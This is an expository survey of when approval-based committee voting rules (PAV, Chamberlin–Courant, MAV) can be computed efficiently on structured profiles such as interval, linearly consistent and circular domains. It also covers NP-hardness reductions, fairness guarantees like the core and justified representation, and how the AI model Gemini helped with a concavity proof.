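Two members are at least as good as one only if the price is at most 1, and at least as good as three only if the price is at least 2, so no price satisfies both conditions. These ballots form the six-voter matrix in Tucker's list, so they are not VI.

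The price method works if the best score is a concave function of the committee size, meaning that each extra seat adds no more to the best score than the seat before it. The remaining step was to prove this for VI.

### Merging two committees

Suppose S and S′ are committees with *k* − 1 and *k* + 1 members in a VI profile. Manurangsi and Sornat prove that one can form a committee of *k* members from the members of S and S′ that scores at least the average of their scores. Applying this to the best committees of both sizes shows that the best score is concave in *k*.

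Take seven voters in VI order:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let S = {a} and S′ = {b, c, d}. Their PAV scores are 4 and 7, so there should be a committee of two that scores at least 5.5. For the proof, a candidate is just a block of voters with a start and an end: a is 1–4, b is 2–3, c is 4–6 and d is 5–7. The construction has three steps:

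1. Sort all the starts, which gives 1, 2, 4, 5, and separately all the ends, which gives 3, 4, 6, 7.
2. Pair the first start with the first end, the second with the second, and so on. This gives the new blocks 1–3, 2–4, 4–6 and 5–7.
3. Put the new blocks alternately into two halves: 1–3 and 4–6 in one, 2–4 and 5–7 in the other.

Each voter lies in as many new blocks as old ones. The number of blocks containing a voter is the number that start at or before that voter minus the number that end before that voter, and the re-pairing changes neither. The new blocks are also valid, because none ends before it starts. At most *j* − 1 of the old blocks start before the *j*-th start in the sorted list, and all the others end at or after it, so the *j*-th end cannot come before the *j*-th start.

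The new blocks end in the same order as they start. The blocks that have started by voter *i* come first in the list, and those that have not yet ended come last, so the blocks that contain voter *i* are consecutive. Taking every other block then divides the blocks that contain voter *i* between the halves with a difference of at most one.

Dividing each voter's approved members evenly between the two committees maximizes the sum of the two scores. A voter who approves two members of one committee and none of the other adds w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> to the sum, while a voter who approves one member of each adds 2w<sub>1</sub>, which is at least as much because the weights never increase. In the example, voters 5 and 6 approve two members of S′ and none of S, so each adds 1.5 to the sum. After the split, each adds 2.

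The two halves together therefore score at least as much as S and S′ together, here 6 + 6 against 4 + 7. Each half has *k* blocks, and at least one half scores no less than the average of S and S′.

### From blocks back to candidates

The halves are not yet committees, because no candidate is approved by exactly voters 1–3 or 2–4. To get back to committees, Manurangsi and Sornat break the re-pairing into small swaps. They list the original blocks by their starts. Whenever two neighbours in the list have their ends in the wrong order, one block lies inside the other, and the two exchange ends. For *u* blocks, repeating this step produces the re-paired blocks after at most about *u*<sup>2</sup> swaps. The example needs one swap, which turns a and b (1–4 and 2–3) into 1–3 and 2–4.

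The proof then undoes the swaps in reverse order. Each reversal turns two overlapping blocks into their union and their overlap, and the chosen half changes as follows:

- If it contains both blocks, it receives both the union and the overlap, and every voter keeps the same number of members.
- If it contains neither, nothing changes.
- If it contains exactly one, it receives the union. Since the union covers the block it replaces, no voter loses a member.

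Undoing all the swaps leaves the half with *k* real candidates and a score at least as high as before. In the example, each half contains one of the two swapped blocks, so each receives candidate *a*. The halves become {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*}, with PAV scores of 6.5 and 7, both above the guaranteed 5.5.

Two committees can also share members, and merging them this way might then elect the same candidate twice. Manurangsi and Sornat therefore elect the shared members first and merge the rest. For a voter who approves two of the shared members, the weights in the merge start from w<sub>3</sub> and still never increase.

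Committees whose sizes differ by more than two can also be merged. The merged committee's size is halfway between theirs, and its score is at least the linear interpolation of their scores. Repeating the merge, which halves the gap each time, produces a committee of any size in between.

The algorithm searches for the critical price by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to *n*. All scores are multiples of 1/D, where D is a common denominator of the weights, so two critical prices cannot be arbitrarily close. The number of halvings therefore grows at most linearly with the length of the input. If no price tried gives a committee of *k* members, the algorithm merges the committees just above and just below the critical price.

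For the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} with two seats, those committees are {a} and {a, b, c, d}. Both contain a, and splitting b, c and d gives {b, d} and {c}. Adding a to the smaller half gives {a, c}, which has the best possible score of 3.5. The algorithm also works if every voter has their own sequence of weights.

### What Gemini contributed

Manurangsi and Sornat say that Gemini, Google's AI model, produced both main ideas, the price method and the proof of concavity. They publish their prompts and its replies, some shortened.

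The authors first asked Gemini Pro to prove that the problem is NP-hard, as Elkind and Lackner had conjectured. Gemini answered that it can be solved in polynomial time and proposed an algorithm that sends *k* units of flow through a network along the line of voters. The algorithm was wrong because one unit could pass through several separate blocks, so the committee could end up with more than *k* members. After the authors pointed this out, Gemini suggested the price method, in essentially the form they later used.

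However, Gemini could not prove concavity. In one attempt, it claimed that adding a row of 1s to a VI matrix keeps it totally unimodular. The authors replied with a counterexample, the matrix for the approval sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Gemini admitted the error and returned to a flow network much like the one the authors had already rejected.

Manurangsi and Sornat then restated concavity as a self-contained problem about blocks on a line and gave it to Gemini Deep Think. Its first reply contained a correct proof with the sorting, re-pairing, splitting and swapping back described above. The proof covered only committees of *k* − 1 and *k* + 1 members and didn't handle shared members. Manurangsi and Sornat checked it, extended it to all sizes, handled the shared members and turned it into a polynomial-time procedure. According to the record, the model gave more than routine help, but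 they had to reject several wrong proofs and isolate the missing statement before the model could prove it.

### Shifting weight to dominating candidates

Avramidis and colleagues kept Peters's program unchanged, including the constraint on the committee size. They proved that under VI its linear program always has a whole-number optimum, even though the matrix is not totally unimodular.

The algorithm starts from any optimal solution, which may elect fractions of candidates. Suppose c dominates d, c is not fully elected, and d is at least partly elected. The algorithm then shifts weight from d to c until c is fully elected or d has no weight left. As with swapping whole candidates, no voter loses, so the score doesn't fall. If the algorithm always picks the pair whose numbers of approvers differ most, every shift reduces the number of pairs that still allow a shift. It therefore stops after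 at most about *m*<sup>2</sup> shifts.

The algorithm then elects the candidates with weight 1 and drops those with weight 0. None of the candidates that still have fractional weights dominates another, so the rest of the election is CI. In a VI profile, a candidate whose approvers start no later and end no earlier than another's dominates that candidate, unless both have the same approvers. Sorting the remaining candidates by their first approver therefore also sorts them by their last, and, as with the re-paired blocks, each voter's approved candidates are consecutive. Dong, Bullinger and colleagues (2025) proved this for a wider domain in *Selecting Interlacing Committees*, which studies committees that connect voters instead of splitting them into camps.

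Peters's theorem covers the smaller CI election, where each voter's weights begin after those for the elected members they approve. It gives a whole-number solution at least as good as the fractional one. The candidates in this solution and those already elected form a winning committee.

In the example with {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, suppose that under CC with two seats the solver gives each of the four candidates half a seat. Candidate a dominates b, so b's half moves to a, which elects a and eliminates b. Candidates c and d have half a seat each, and neither dominates the other. Giving the last seat to c yields {a, c}, which covers all three voters.

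### When the first answer is already a committee

For PAV, the algorithm never needs to shift anything. Avramidis and colleagues proved that when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, as they are in PAV, every optimal vertex of the linear program has integer coordinates.

With positive weights, moving weight from a dominated candidate to a dominating one strictly raises the score, because at least one voter gains and none loses. No such move is therefore possible in an optimal solution. If an optimal solution still contained fractions, the fractional candidates would form a CI election. The program for that election has only integer corners, so the fractional part would not be a corner. One could then change it slightly in some direction, and equally in the opposite direction, without violating a constraint. Both changes would also be possible in the full program, so the full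 solution would not be a corner either.

Peters's 2016 program therefore already solved PAV under VI, although this had not yet been proved. As under CI, a solver that returns an optimal corner does not need the order.

For CC, an optimal corner can be fractional. With the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} and two seats, selecting half of each candidate gives each voter one full representative. This scores 3, the most any committee can reach, and the four equations above make it a corner. Avramidis and colleagues present this example with all weights zero and extend it to CC by adding a fifth candidate and a third seat, but the original four candidates and two seats are enough. Whole committees such as {a, b} also score 3, so the linear program has a whole optimum too, but the solver may return the fractional one, which the shifts then turn into a committee.

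### How the two proofs compare

Nested blocks are the obstacle in both proofs. If no block lies strictly inside another, the blocks start and end in the same order, and the profile is CI. Manurangsi and Sornat remove the nesting by exchanging the ends of blocks, and must then convert the result back to real candidates. Avramidis and colleagues avoid this conversion because they remove the nesting by shifting weight between real candidates.

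Avramidis and colleagues reasonably regard their proof as simpler. Their algorithm solves two linear programs, or one for PAV, while the price search solves a new one at every step. They also use VI only to show that the profile is CI once no candidate dominates another, so their result extends to any domain with that property. The merging theorem, however, applies to any two committees, including ones that are far from the best, and builds the new committee using only their members.

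Under VI, however, the best committee's score is concave in *k* if and only if the linear program always has a whole-number optimum. Averaging a solution for *k* − 1 seats with one for *k* + 1 gives a permitted, possibly fractional, solution for *k* seats with the average score. The linear program's best score is therefore always concave in *k*, and if it always equals the best committee's score, that score is concave too. Conversely, if the best committee's score is concave, then for each *k* some fixed penalty per member makes the best committee of *k* members optimal among committees of all sizes. No fractional solution can do better at that penalty, because the program without the size constraint has a whole-number optimum. So no fractional solution with *k* seats can outscore the best committee of *k* members.

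Both algorithms depend on a linear-programming solver. Manurangsi and Sornat leave open whether a purely combinatorial algorithm exists, for VI as well as for CI.

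## How far beyond a single line does easy computation reach?

Under CI, each voter covers a stretch of the line and each candidate is a point on it. Under VI, the candidates cover stretches and the voters are points. A profile is voter-candidate interval (VCI) if one can give every voter and every candidate an interval on the same line so that voters approve exactly the candidates whose intervals overlap their own. Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections*, describe these intervals by positions and radii:

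*i* approves *c* exactly when |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>c</sub>| ≤ r<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>c</sub>.

The voter's radius r<sub>i</sub> represents willingness to compromise, and the candidate's radius s<sub>c</sub> represents charisma. The profile is CI if every s<sub>c</sub> is 0 and VI if every r<sub>i</sub> is 0.

The ballots {a, b}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {a, b, c, d} are VCI but neither CI nor VI. CI would require b to be next to a, c and d in an order of the candidates, and VI would require the last voter to be next to the other three in an order of the voters, but no position in an order has more than two neighbours. The ballots are VCI because b and the last voter can have intervals that cover the whole line, while a, c and d have separate short intervals that they share with the first, second and third voters respectively.

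Godziszewski and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for CC on VCI profiles and left the complexity of the other Thiele rules open. Avramidis and colleagues settled it for all of them in 2026, on an even wider domain.

### From overlap to containment

That wider domain is the set of linearly consistent (LC) profiles, which Pierczyński and Skowron introduced in 2022. A profile is LC if one can order the candidates and the voters so that no 0 in the matrix has both a 1 to its right in the same row and a 1 below it in the same column.

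Every VCI profile is LC. To see this, sort the voters and the candidates by where their intervals start, and take a voter who rejects a candidate. If the candidate's interval ends before the voter's starts, it also ends before any later voter's starts, so the candidate's entries for all later voters are 0. Likewise, if the voter's interval ends first, the voter's entries for all later candidates are 0.

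The converse fails, as this profile shows:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No 0 breaks the LC condition. But suppose intervals with these starting orders existed. Voter v6 rejects e but the later voter v7 approves e, so v6's interval must end before e's starts, and therefore before f's starts. Voter v5 rejects f but approves the later candidate g, so f's interval must end before v5's starts, and therefore before v6's starts. Then v6's and f's intervals would each have to end before the other starts, which is impossible. Avramidis and colleagues adapted a proof from a 1989 paper on directed graphs to show that every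 other order leads to such a contradiction. Graph theorists had studied both domains under other names, but the relationship between the two was unknown in social choice.

LC profiles are also exactly the profiles in which voters and candidates can be assigned intervals so that a voter approves a candidate if and only if the voter's interval contains the candidate's. If the voters are numbered 1 to *n* and the candidates 1 to *m* in LC order, voter *i*'s interval can run from *i* to *n* + *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of the last candidate *i* approves, and candidate *c*'s interval from the number of *c*'s last approver to *n* + *c*. Voter *i*'s interval then contains *c*'s exactly when *c* has an approver at or after *i* and *i* approves a candidate at or after *c*. In an LC order, this means that *i* approves *c*. If the intervals are seen as ranges of opinion, voters under VCI approve the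 candidates whose range overlaps their own, while under LC they approve only candidates whose whole range lies within their own.

Thiele rules stay easy to compute on LC profiles because removing the dominated candidates leaves a CI profile, as it does under VI. In the approval matrix, LC rules out any 0 that has a 1 to its right and a 1 below it. Suppose voter *i* approves a and c but not b, which lies between them in the LC order. No later voter can approve b, because *i*'s 0 at b would then have a 1 below it as well as the 1 at c to its right. Any earlier voter who approves b must also approve a, because a 0 at a would have the 1 at b to its right and *i*'s 1 below it. So a dominates b, and once the dominated candidates are removed, every ballot is an unbroken stretch of the order.

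The method from the last section then applies unchanged, and for PAV every optimal corner solution again consists of whole numbers. The algorithm doesn't need to find the intervals first, because it only compares candidates' approvers. The same argument covers MAV, which Godziszewski and colleagues had also asked about for VCI. Moving weight from a dominated candidate to one that dominates it never takes a voter below the number of approved members that a given distance requires, and the remaining CI election has a whole-number solution.

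### Candidates on a circle

The profile with ballots {a, c}, {c, e}, {b, e}, {b, d} and {a, d} is not LC, since no candidate dominates another and the profile is not CI. But if the candidates are placed around a circle in the order a, c, e, b, d, every ballot is an arc. Peters and Lackner (2020) studied such profiles in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*. Their examples include choosing the time of a daily meeting and the site of an airport on the edge of a city. Joining the ends of a political line also gives a circle, on which a ballot that approves both extremes and rejects the centre can be an arc.

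It is easy to check whether ballots fit on a circle, because the candidates outside an arc also form an arc. If we pick any candidate and swap approved and disapproved on every ballot that contains it, the original ballots fit on a circle exactly when the new ones are CI. No new ballot contains the chosen candidate, so the circle can be cut open there without splitting any ballot.

The same swap makes the election easy to compute. With the circle cut between d and a, the ballot {a, d} is in two pieces. But the committee has exactly *k* members, so the number on this ballot is *k* minus the number among c, e and b:

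y<sub>a</sub> + y<sub>d</sub> = *k* − y<sub>c</sub> − y<sub>e</sub> − y<sub>b</sub>.

The row for this voter now has one block of −1s instead of two separate blocks of 1s. Every row is a single block, so the matrix is totally unimodular, and the linear program finds a winning committee for every Thiele rule. The same rewriting works for the minimums for MAV.

The constraint on committee size breaks total unimodularity under VI but restores it on a circle. The equations a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1 still have the solution of one half each, but this adds up to 1.5 seats, and the constraint requires a whole number. The earlier election with a fractional optimum needed two separate rings, whose halves add up to three seats, and two such rings don't fit on one circle.

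When full rankings are single-peaked on a tree, there is always at least one candidate whom no rival beats head to head, but when they are single-peaked on a circle, every candidate can lose to some rival. Peters and Lackner observe that computation is nevertheless often easy on circles, and less reliably so on trees.

### Why a star is already too much

A tree is a network of points and links without loops, and a line is the simplest kind. VCI can be generalised by giving each voter and candidate a connected piece of a tree, so that a voter approves a candidate when their pieces share a point. Avramidis and colleagues prove that CC is NP-hard on this domain even if the tree is a star, which has one centre linked to all the other points, its leaves.

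The reduction starts from Set Cover, an NP-hard problem that asks whether *k* of the given sets together contain all elements. Each set becomes a candidate on its own leaf. Each element becomes a voter whose piece consists of the centre and the leaves of the sets that contain the element. Voters then approve exactly the candidates whose sets contain their element, so a committee of *k* covers all voters if and only if the corresponding sets cover all elements.

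Suppose the elements are 1 to 4, the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and there are two seats. Each element becomes a voter, and each set becomes a leaf of a star. Voter 1 has the centre and the first leaf, voter 2 the centre and the first two leaves, voter 3 the centre and the last two leaves, and voter 4 the centre and the last leaf. Electing the first and third sets covers every voter.

On a line, a connected piece that contains two points must also contain everything between them, which limits the possible ballots. On a star, only the centre lies between two leaves. If every candidate is placed on a leaf and the centre is left empty, adding the centre connects any set of candidates without adding another candidate. Restricting profiles to those that fit on a star therefore excludes none.

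The reduction also works when every point, including the centre, must have a candidate. All element voters approve the central candidate, who would cover them all alone, so Avramidis and colleagues add *L* voters for each leaf who approve only that leaf's candidate, where *L* is at least the number *n* of elements. Giving a seat to the centre instead of a leaf loses *L* voters and gains at most *n*, so covering *n* + *kL* voters still requires a set cover.

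Stars cause less computational difficulty for rankings than for approval ballots. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the ranking version of CC when the tree has a bounded number of inner points, and a star has only one. If rankings are single-peaked on a star, every voter puts the centre first or second, so under the usual points for rank the centre gets a top or near-top score from everyone. On approval ballots, by contrast, the extra voters for the leaves give the centre nothing.

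### Trees with stricter ballots

In *On the Tree Representations of Dichotomous Preferences*, Yang (2019) placed one candidate at each point of a tree and asked how much the shape of ballots must be restricted to make the problem easy. He considered four increasingly strict conditions, under which each ballot must form a connected piece of the tree, a path, a path that follows arrows on the links, or a path that starts at a fixed root and leads away from it. For example, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} are all paths on a star with centre a, but no choice of arrows works for all three. Two of the three links must both point towards a or both point away from it, so the ballot that uses those two links can't follow the arrows.

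Polynomial-time algorithms recognise all these domains. To recognise paths from a root, the algorithm first splits the profile into parts that share no candidates. Each part must have a candidate whom all its voters approve. The algorithm places these candidates nearest the root, deletes them, and repeats on what remains.

Profiles with root paths are VI. A depth-first walk through the tree of candidates reaches the ends of all ballots containing a given candidate in one unbroken run, so ordering voters by when the walk first reaches the ends of their ballots gives a VI order. Yang's algorithm for Thiele rules on profiles with root paths predates the VI result by seven years.

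| Shape of each ballot | PAV | CC | MAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| path from the root | easy | easy | easy |
| path along arrows | hard on a star | hard on a star | easy on a star |
| any path | hard on a star | hard on a star | hard on a star |
| any connected piece | hard on a star | hard on a star | hard on a star |

For CC with arrows, Yang reduces from Partial Vertex Cover, which asks whether *p* points of a network can touch at least ℓ links. This problem is NP-hard even when the points split into two sides and every link joins one side to the other. Points become candidates, and each of the *n* links becomes a voter who approves its two endpoints and an extra candidate d at the centre of the star. Arrows lead from one side into d and from d to the other side, so every ballot follows the arrows. Another *n* voters per point approve only that point. With *p* seats, a committee that includes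 d covers at most *pn* voters, so covering at least *pn* + ℓ voters requires *p* points that touch at least ℓ links.

Yang listed the complexity of PAV on this domain as open, but the same construction works with different numbers of voters. Six voters cast each link's ballot, and enough voters approve only d to guarantee it a seat. For each point with *g* links, 2(Δ − *g*) voters approve only that point, where Δ is the largest number of links at any point. There are *p* + 1 seats. Once d is elected, a link's six voters add 3 to the score if one endpoint is elected and 5 if both are. Each elected point with *g* links thus adds 3*g* + 2(Δ − *g*) = 2Δ + *g*, and the score drops by 1 for each link with both endpoints elected. The total is a constant plus the number of links touched, so PAV is NP-hard here too.

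The voters, rather than the candidates, can also be placed on the tree. If each candidate's approvers form a path from the root, the profile is CI and all three rules are easy to compute. If they form any path, CC and MAV are easy on a star, and Yang left PAV open. If they form any connected piece, all three rules are hard on a star and also on a comb, which is a path (the spine) with one extra point (a tooth) attached to each of its points. The rules are therefore hard even when no point has more than three neighbours. In Yang's proof, every candidate is approved by all the voters on the spine and any three on the teeth.

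### Two dimensions

Political positions may need two axes, such as personal and economic freedom. When all voters share the same approval radius, positions on a line give the DUE domain, which lies inside both CI and VI. Godziszewski and colleagues prove that in the plane, MAV and every Thiele rule except AV are NP-hard, even when all voters share the same radius and everyone's position is known.

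For PAV and CC, their proof is a geometric version of the reduction from Independent Set in the first section, where points become candidates and links become voters who approve both endpoints. It starts from a network that can be drawn without crossings and has three links at every point. Each point becomes a coin, and each link becomes a chain of touching coins. Each chain has an even number of coins, so together the chains increase the size of the largest independent set by half the number of coins in them. A candidate stands at the centre of every coin and a voter at every spot where two coins touch. If the approval radius is half the width of a coin, each voter approves exactly the two candidates whose coins touch there. Coins with only two neighbours get one more voter at the centre, so every candidate has three approvers. A committee of *r* members reaches a score of 3*r* only if no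 two of their coins touch.

The result also holds when the candidates, rather than the voters, have the radius, and in more than two dimensions. Godziszewski and colleagues still computed winners in practice. For each of their settings, they drew 2,000 random elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, and used integer programming for the rules that are hard to compute.

### Ballots that almost fit

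In real elections, a few voters or candidates may not fit the line. A natural way to measure how far an election is from a domain such as CI is to count the candidates or voters one has to delete to reach it.

If deleting a set D of candidates leaves a CI profile, one can try all 2<sup>|D|</sup> choices of which members of D are elected. For each choice, filling the remaining seats is a CI election, which the linear program can solve after each voter's weights are shifted to account for the elected members of D they approve. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* uses candidate deletion in this way. The election with two separate rings, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {d, e}, {e, f} and {d, f}, becomes CI when a and d are deleted, so four linear programs solve it, whereas the single program gave a fractional solution. Deleting ten candidates requires 1,024 programs,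 but deleting 40 requires about a trillion. The approach also works for VI, LC and the circle, because the algorithms for those domains allow each voter to have their own weights.

Deleted voters are harder to handle because their ballots still count. For CC, the algorithm that moves along a CI order can also record which deleted voters already have a representative, which doubles the work for each one. For PAV, the algorithm would have to record much more, and the linear program loses its guarantee after adding a single ballot. For example, the ballots {a, b} and {a, c} are CI, but adding {a, d} produces the determinant −2 from the last section.

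One can also ignore *d* such voters when choosing the committee. Its score over all voters is then at most *d*(w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>) below the best possible, or at most *d* voters for CC. However, the ignored voters have no influence on which committee is chosen.

Finding the fewest voters to delete to make a profile CI is NP-hard. If every ballot names two candidates, each ballot can be drawn as a link between two points that represent those candidates, and the profile is CI exactly when the links form separate chains. With *m* candidates and no two identical ballots, one can therefore keep *m* − 1 voters only if some route along the links visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard. Swapping the rows and columns of the approval matrix shows that finding the fewest candidates to delete to reach VI is NP-hard as well.

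Small deletion sets are easier to find. Trying all sets of at most *d* candidates takes roughly *m*<sup>d</sup> runs of a linear-time test. For VEI, the finite list of forbidden patterns gives a faster search. Each pattern involves at most three candidates, and at least one of them must be deleted, so the search has at most 3<sup>d</sup> branches, or 243 for *d* = 5. This argument doesn't work for CI or VI, because the rings in Tucker's list can involve any number of candidates.

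An integer-programming solver can run without being given a deletion set D. If it happens to fix the candidates in D first, it tries at most 2<sup>|D|</sup> combinations, and every remaining linear program then has a whole-number optimum.

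## Does structure also guarantee fairer outcomes?

Under CI or VI, a computer can quickly find the committee that a Thiele rule selects, but that committee may still be unfair to some voters. Some fairness requirements are so strict that no committee meets them on certain profiles. Structure guarantees that some of these requirements can be met, but others can be impossible to satisfy even with six voters on a line.

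### Committees that no group can reject

With *n* voters and *k* seats, the proportional share of a group S of voters is *k*·|S|/*n* seats. A committee W is in the core if no group S has a set T of at most *k*·|S|/*n* candidates such that every member of S approves more candidates in T than in W.

PAV can miss the core even on very orderly profiles. Take three voters and 12 seats:

- v1 approves a and b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>6</sub>.
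- v2 approves b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>6</sub> and c.
- v3 approves d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>6</sub>.

These ballots are both CI and VI. PAV elects all the b's and all the d's, because v3's sixth approved member adds 1/6 to the score, while a or c would add only 1/7. But v1 and v2 make up two thirds of the voters and can therefore claim eight seats. If those seats went to a, c and the six b's, v1 and v2 would each have seven approved members instead of six.

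*Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2021) uses a similar example with eight seats. The printed example fails because the pair's proposal needs six seats but their share is only 5⅓, though the version with 12 seats supports the paper's claim.

*Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) proves that every CI profile and every VI profile has a committee in the core, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. The proof also covers the wider domain of linearly consistent profiles. The paper calls it a major open question whether such a committee always exists for approval ballots in general. For full rankings the core can be empty, but not if the rankings are single-peaked or single-crossing.

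Their algorithm, slightly simplified, gives each voter control of *k*/*n* of a seat. (If *n*/*k* is not a whole number, one first replaces each voter with *k* copies.) Under VI the candidates are sorted by their first approver, and under CI the voters are sorted by the first candidate they approve. Then:

1. Going along the line, each voter puts their share towards the first candidate on their ballot who does not yet have a full seat. Voters with no such candidate sit out.
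2. Candidates with a full seat are elected, and the voters who paid for them leave.
3. Of the remaining voters who paid for someone, the first and every (*n*/*k*)-th one after that get their candidate elected.

In the example, each voter controls four seats. Voter v1 uses them for a and three b's, v2 for the other three b's and c, and v3 for four d's. Voters v1 and v2 each approve seven members of this committee and v3 approves four, and the committee is in the core.

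The argument that no group can reject the result starts from the committee after step 1, which may contain fractions of candidates. Suppose a group could do better with its own shares, and let *i* be its last member on the line. Because of how the two lines match, we can assume that the group's proposal also contains the share that *i* contributed. Removing *i* and this share leaves a smaller group that could already do better before *i*'s turn. Repeating this leads to a contradiction, because it ends with a single voter, who cannot do better with one share than by using it on an approved candidate.

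Step 3 rounds the fractions to whole members. Voters further along the line never pay for an earlier candidate, so the remaining voters who paid for candidates on any given ballot are consecutive. Every *n*/*k* consecutive voters include one whose candidate wins a seat, so each voter loses less than one approved member in the rounding. A group could reject the final committee only if each of its voters gained at least one more approved member. These voters would then also do better than under the fractional committee, which is impossible.

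### What each voter can claim

A committee can be in the core while some voters have no approved member, because a single satisfied voter is enough to stop a group from rejecting it. In *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021) proposed individual representation, which sets a minimum number of approved members for each voter. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ·*n*/*k* voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates. Each voter must have at least as many approved members as the largest ℓ for which they belong to an ℓ-cohesive group.

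Often no committee gives every voter as many approved members as they can claim. Suppose there are 12 voters, three seats and eight candidates in four pairs. Four voters each approve a different pair, and the other eight approve everyone. Each of the four forms a group of nine with those eight, and the whole group approves the same pair. A group needs only eight voters to claim two seats, so each of the four can claim two members. But a three-member committee can't include someone from every pair, so at least one of the four gets nobody. In larger versions of this example, a voter who can claim *k* − 1 of the *k* seats gets none.

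This profile is CI because the candidates in each pair can be placed next to each other on the line. The CI property therefore guarantees that a committee in the core exists, but it guarantees nothing for individual voters.

The profile is not VI, because only two of the four voters could stand next to the eight who approve everyone. Under VI, an algorithm by Brill and colleagues always gives a voter with claim *f* at least *f*/2 − 2 approved members. The group behind a voter's claim is then a stretch of the line that contains the voter. The algorithm goes along the line from left to right and gives each voter at least half as many approved members, rounded down, as the part of the stretch from that voter onwards deserves. It then does the same from right to left for the part before the voter. Each pass uses at most half the seats.

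No algorithm can guarantee every voter much more than half the seats they can claim when there are many seats. Suppose there are four seats, the first voter approves three candidates, the last voter approves three others, and everyone between them approves all six. The first and last voters can each claim three seats, but one of them will get at most two candidates they approve. With more seats, the share of a claim that an algorithm can guarantee falls towards one half.

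The guarantee gives nothing to voters whose claim is four or less, but for larger claims it is stronger than what the usual rules achieve. In one VI election with 28 voters and 14 seats, a voter with a claim of seven gets only one approved member under PAV, while the guarantee requires two.

Brill and colleagues also generated random elections with 100 voters and 50 candidates. Almost all the VI elections had a committee that provides individual representation, but almost none of the CI elections did unless there were more than 35 seats. They attribute the CI result partly to how they generated the ballots, since almost a fifth of those voters approved at least a fifth of the candidates and so belonged to many cohesive groups.

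### A member for every group

Individual representation gives larger groups more committee members. If the aim is to cover as many different views as possible, one member per group may be enough. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) studies two such requirements for groups of at least *n*/*k* voters who share an approved candidate. Under semi-strong justified representation, every voter in such a group must approve at least one committee member, while strong justified representation also requires that they all approve the same one.

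Six voters and three seats are enough to show that semi-strong representation can be impossible on a line:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two voters are enough for a seat, so each candidate's approvers form a group that deserves a committee member. Voters v1, v3, v4 and v6 each approve only one candidate, a different one for each voter, so at least one of them has no approved candidate on the committee. The profile is CI and VI, and even fits the model where all voters have the same approval radius (DUE).

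The extremal domains avoid this problem. Under CEI every non-empty ballot contains the first or the last candidate on the line, so electing these two gives everyone who approves anybody a member. Under VEI it is enough to elect the top candidates of the two nested chains, because every other candidate's approvers all approve one of these two. (With a single seat, a group that deserves a member is the whole electorate, so one candidate satisfies everyone in it.)

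The VEI argument also gives strong representation, but the CEI argument does not. For example, with two seats and the CEI ballots {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c, d}, {c, d} and {d}, each candidate has three approvers, enough for a seat, who share no other candidate. Strong representation would therefore require electing all four candidates.

| Domain | Members guaranteed to a voter with claim *f* | Semi-strong representation always possible? | Strong representation always possible? |
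|---|---|---|---|
| PART | *f* | yes | yes |
| VEI | *f*/2 | yes | yes |
| CEI | *f*/2 | yes | no |
| DUE, VI | *f*/2 − 2 | no | no |
| CI | none | no | no |

When no committee satisfies every group, one can still try to satisfy the group of approvers for as many candidates as possible. This is NP-hard in general for both requirements, but Chingoma and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for CI and VI. For strong representation under CI, the candidates that all of a group's members approve form a stretch of the line. The task is then to place *k* points that hit as many of these stretches as possible, which is known to be easy.

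Fairness requirements can also conflict. Brill and colleagues describe an election with eight voters and four seats, where four voters approve {a, b} and the others approve {c, d, e}, {c}, {d} and {e}. Semi-strong representation requires c, d and e, which leaves only one seat for a and b. But the first four voters are half of the electorate and can claim two seats, so a committee in the core must contain both a and b. The profile is CI, so the conflict can arise even when the candidates lie on a line.

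### Averages within groups

Fairness can also be measured by how well cohesive groups do on average, rather than by a minimum for each voter. A committee has proportionality degree *f* if the voters in every ℓ-cohesive group approve, on average, at least *f*(ℓ) committee members. PAV committees always reach ℓ − 1. The ideal value is ℓ, but structured preferences do not guarantee that any committee can reach it. In the example with six voters, a committee of three leaves out one candidate. Of the two voters who approve that candidate, one approves a single committee member and the other approves none, so their average is 1/2 instead of 1.

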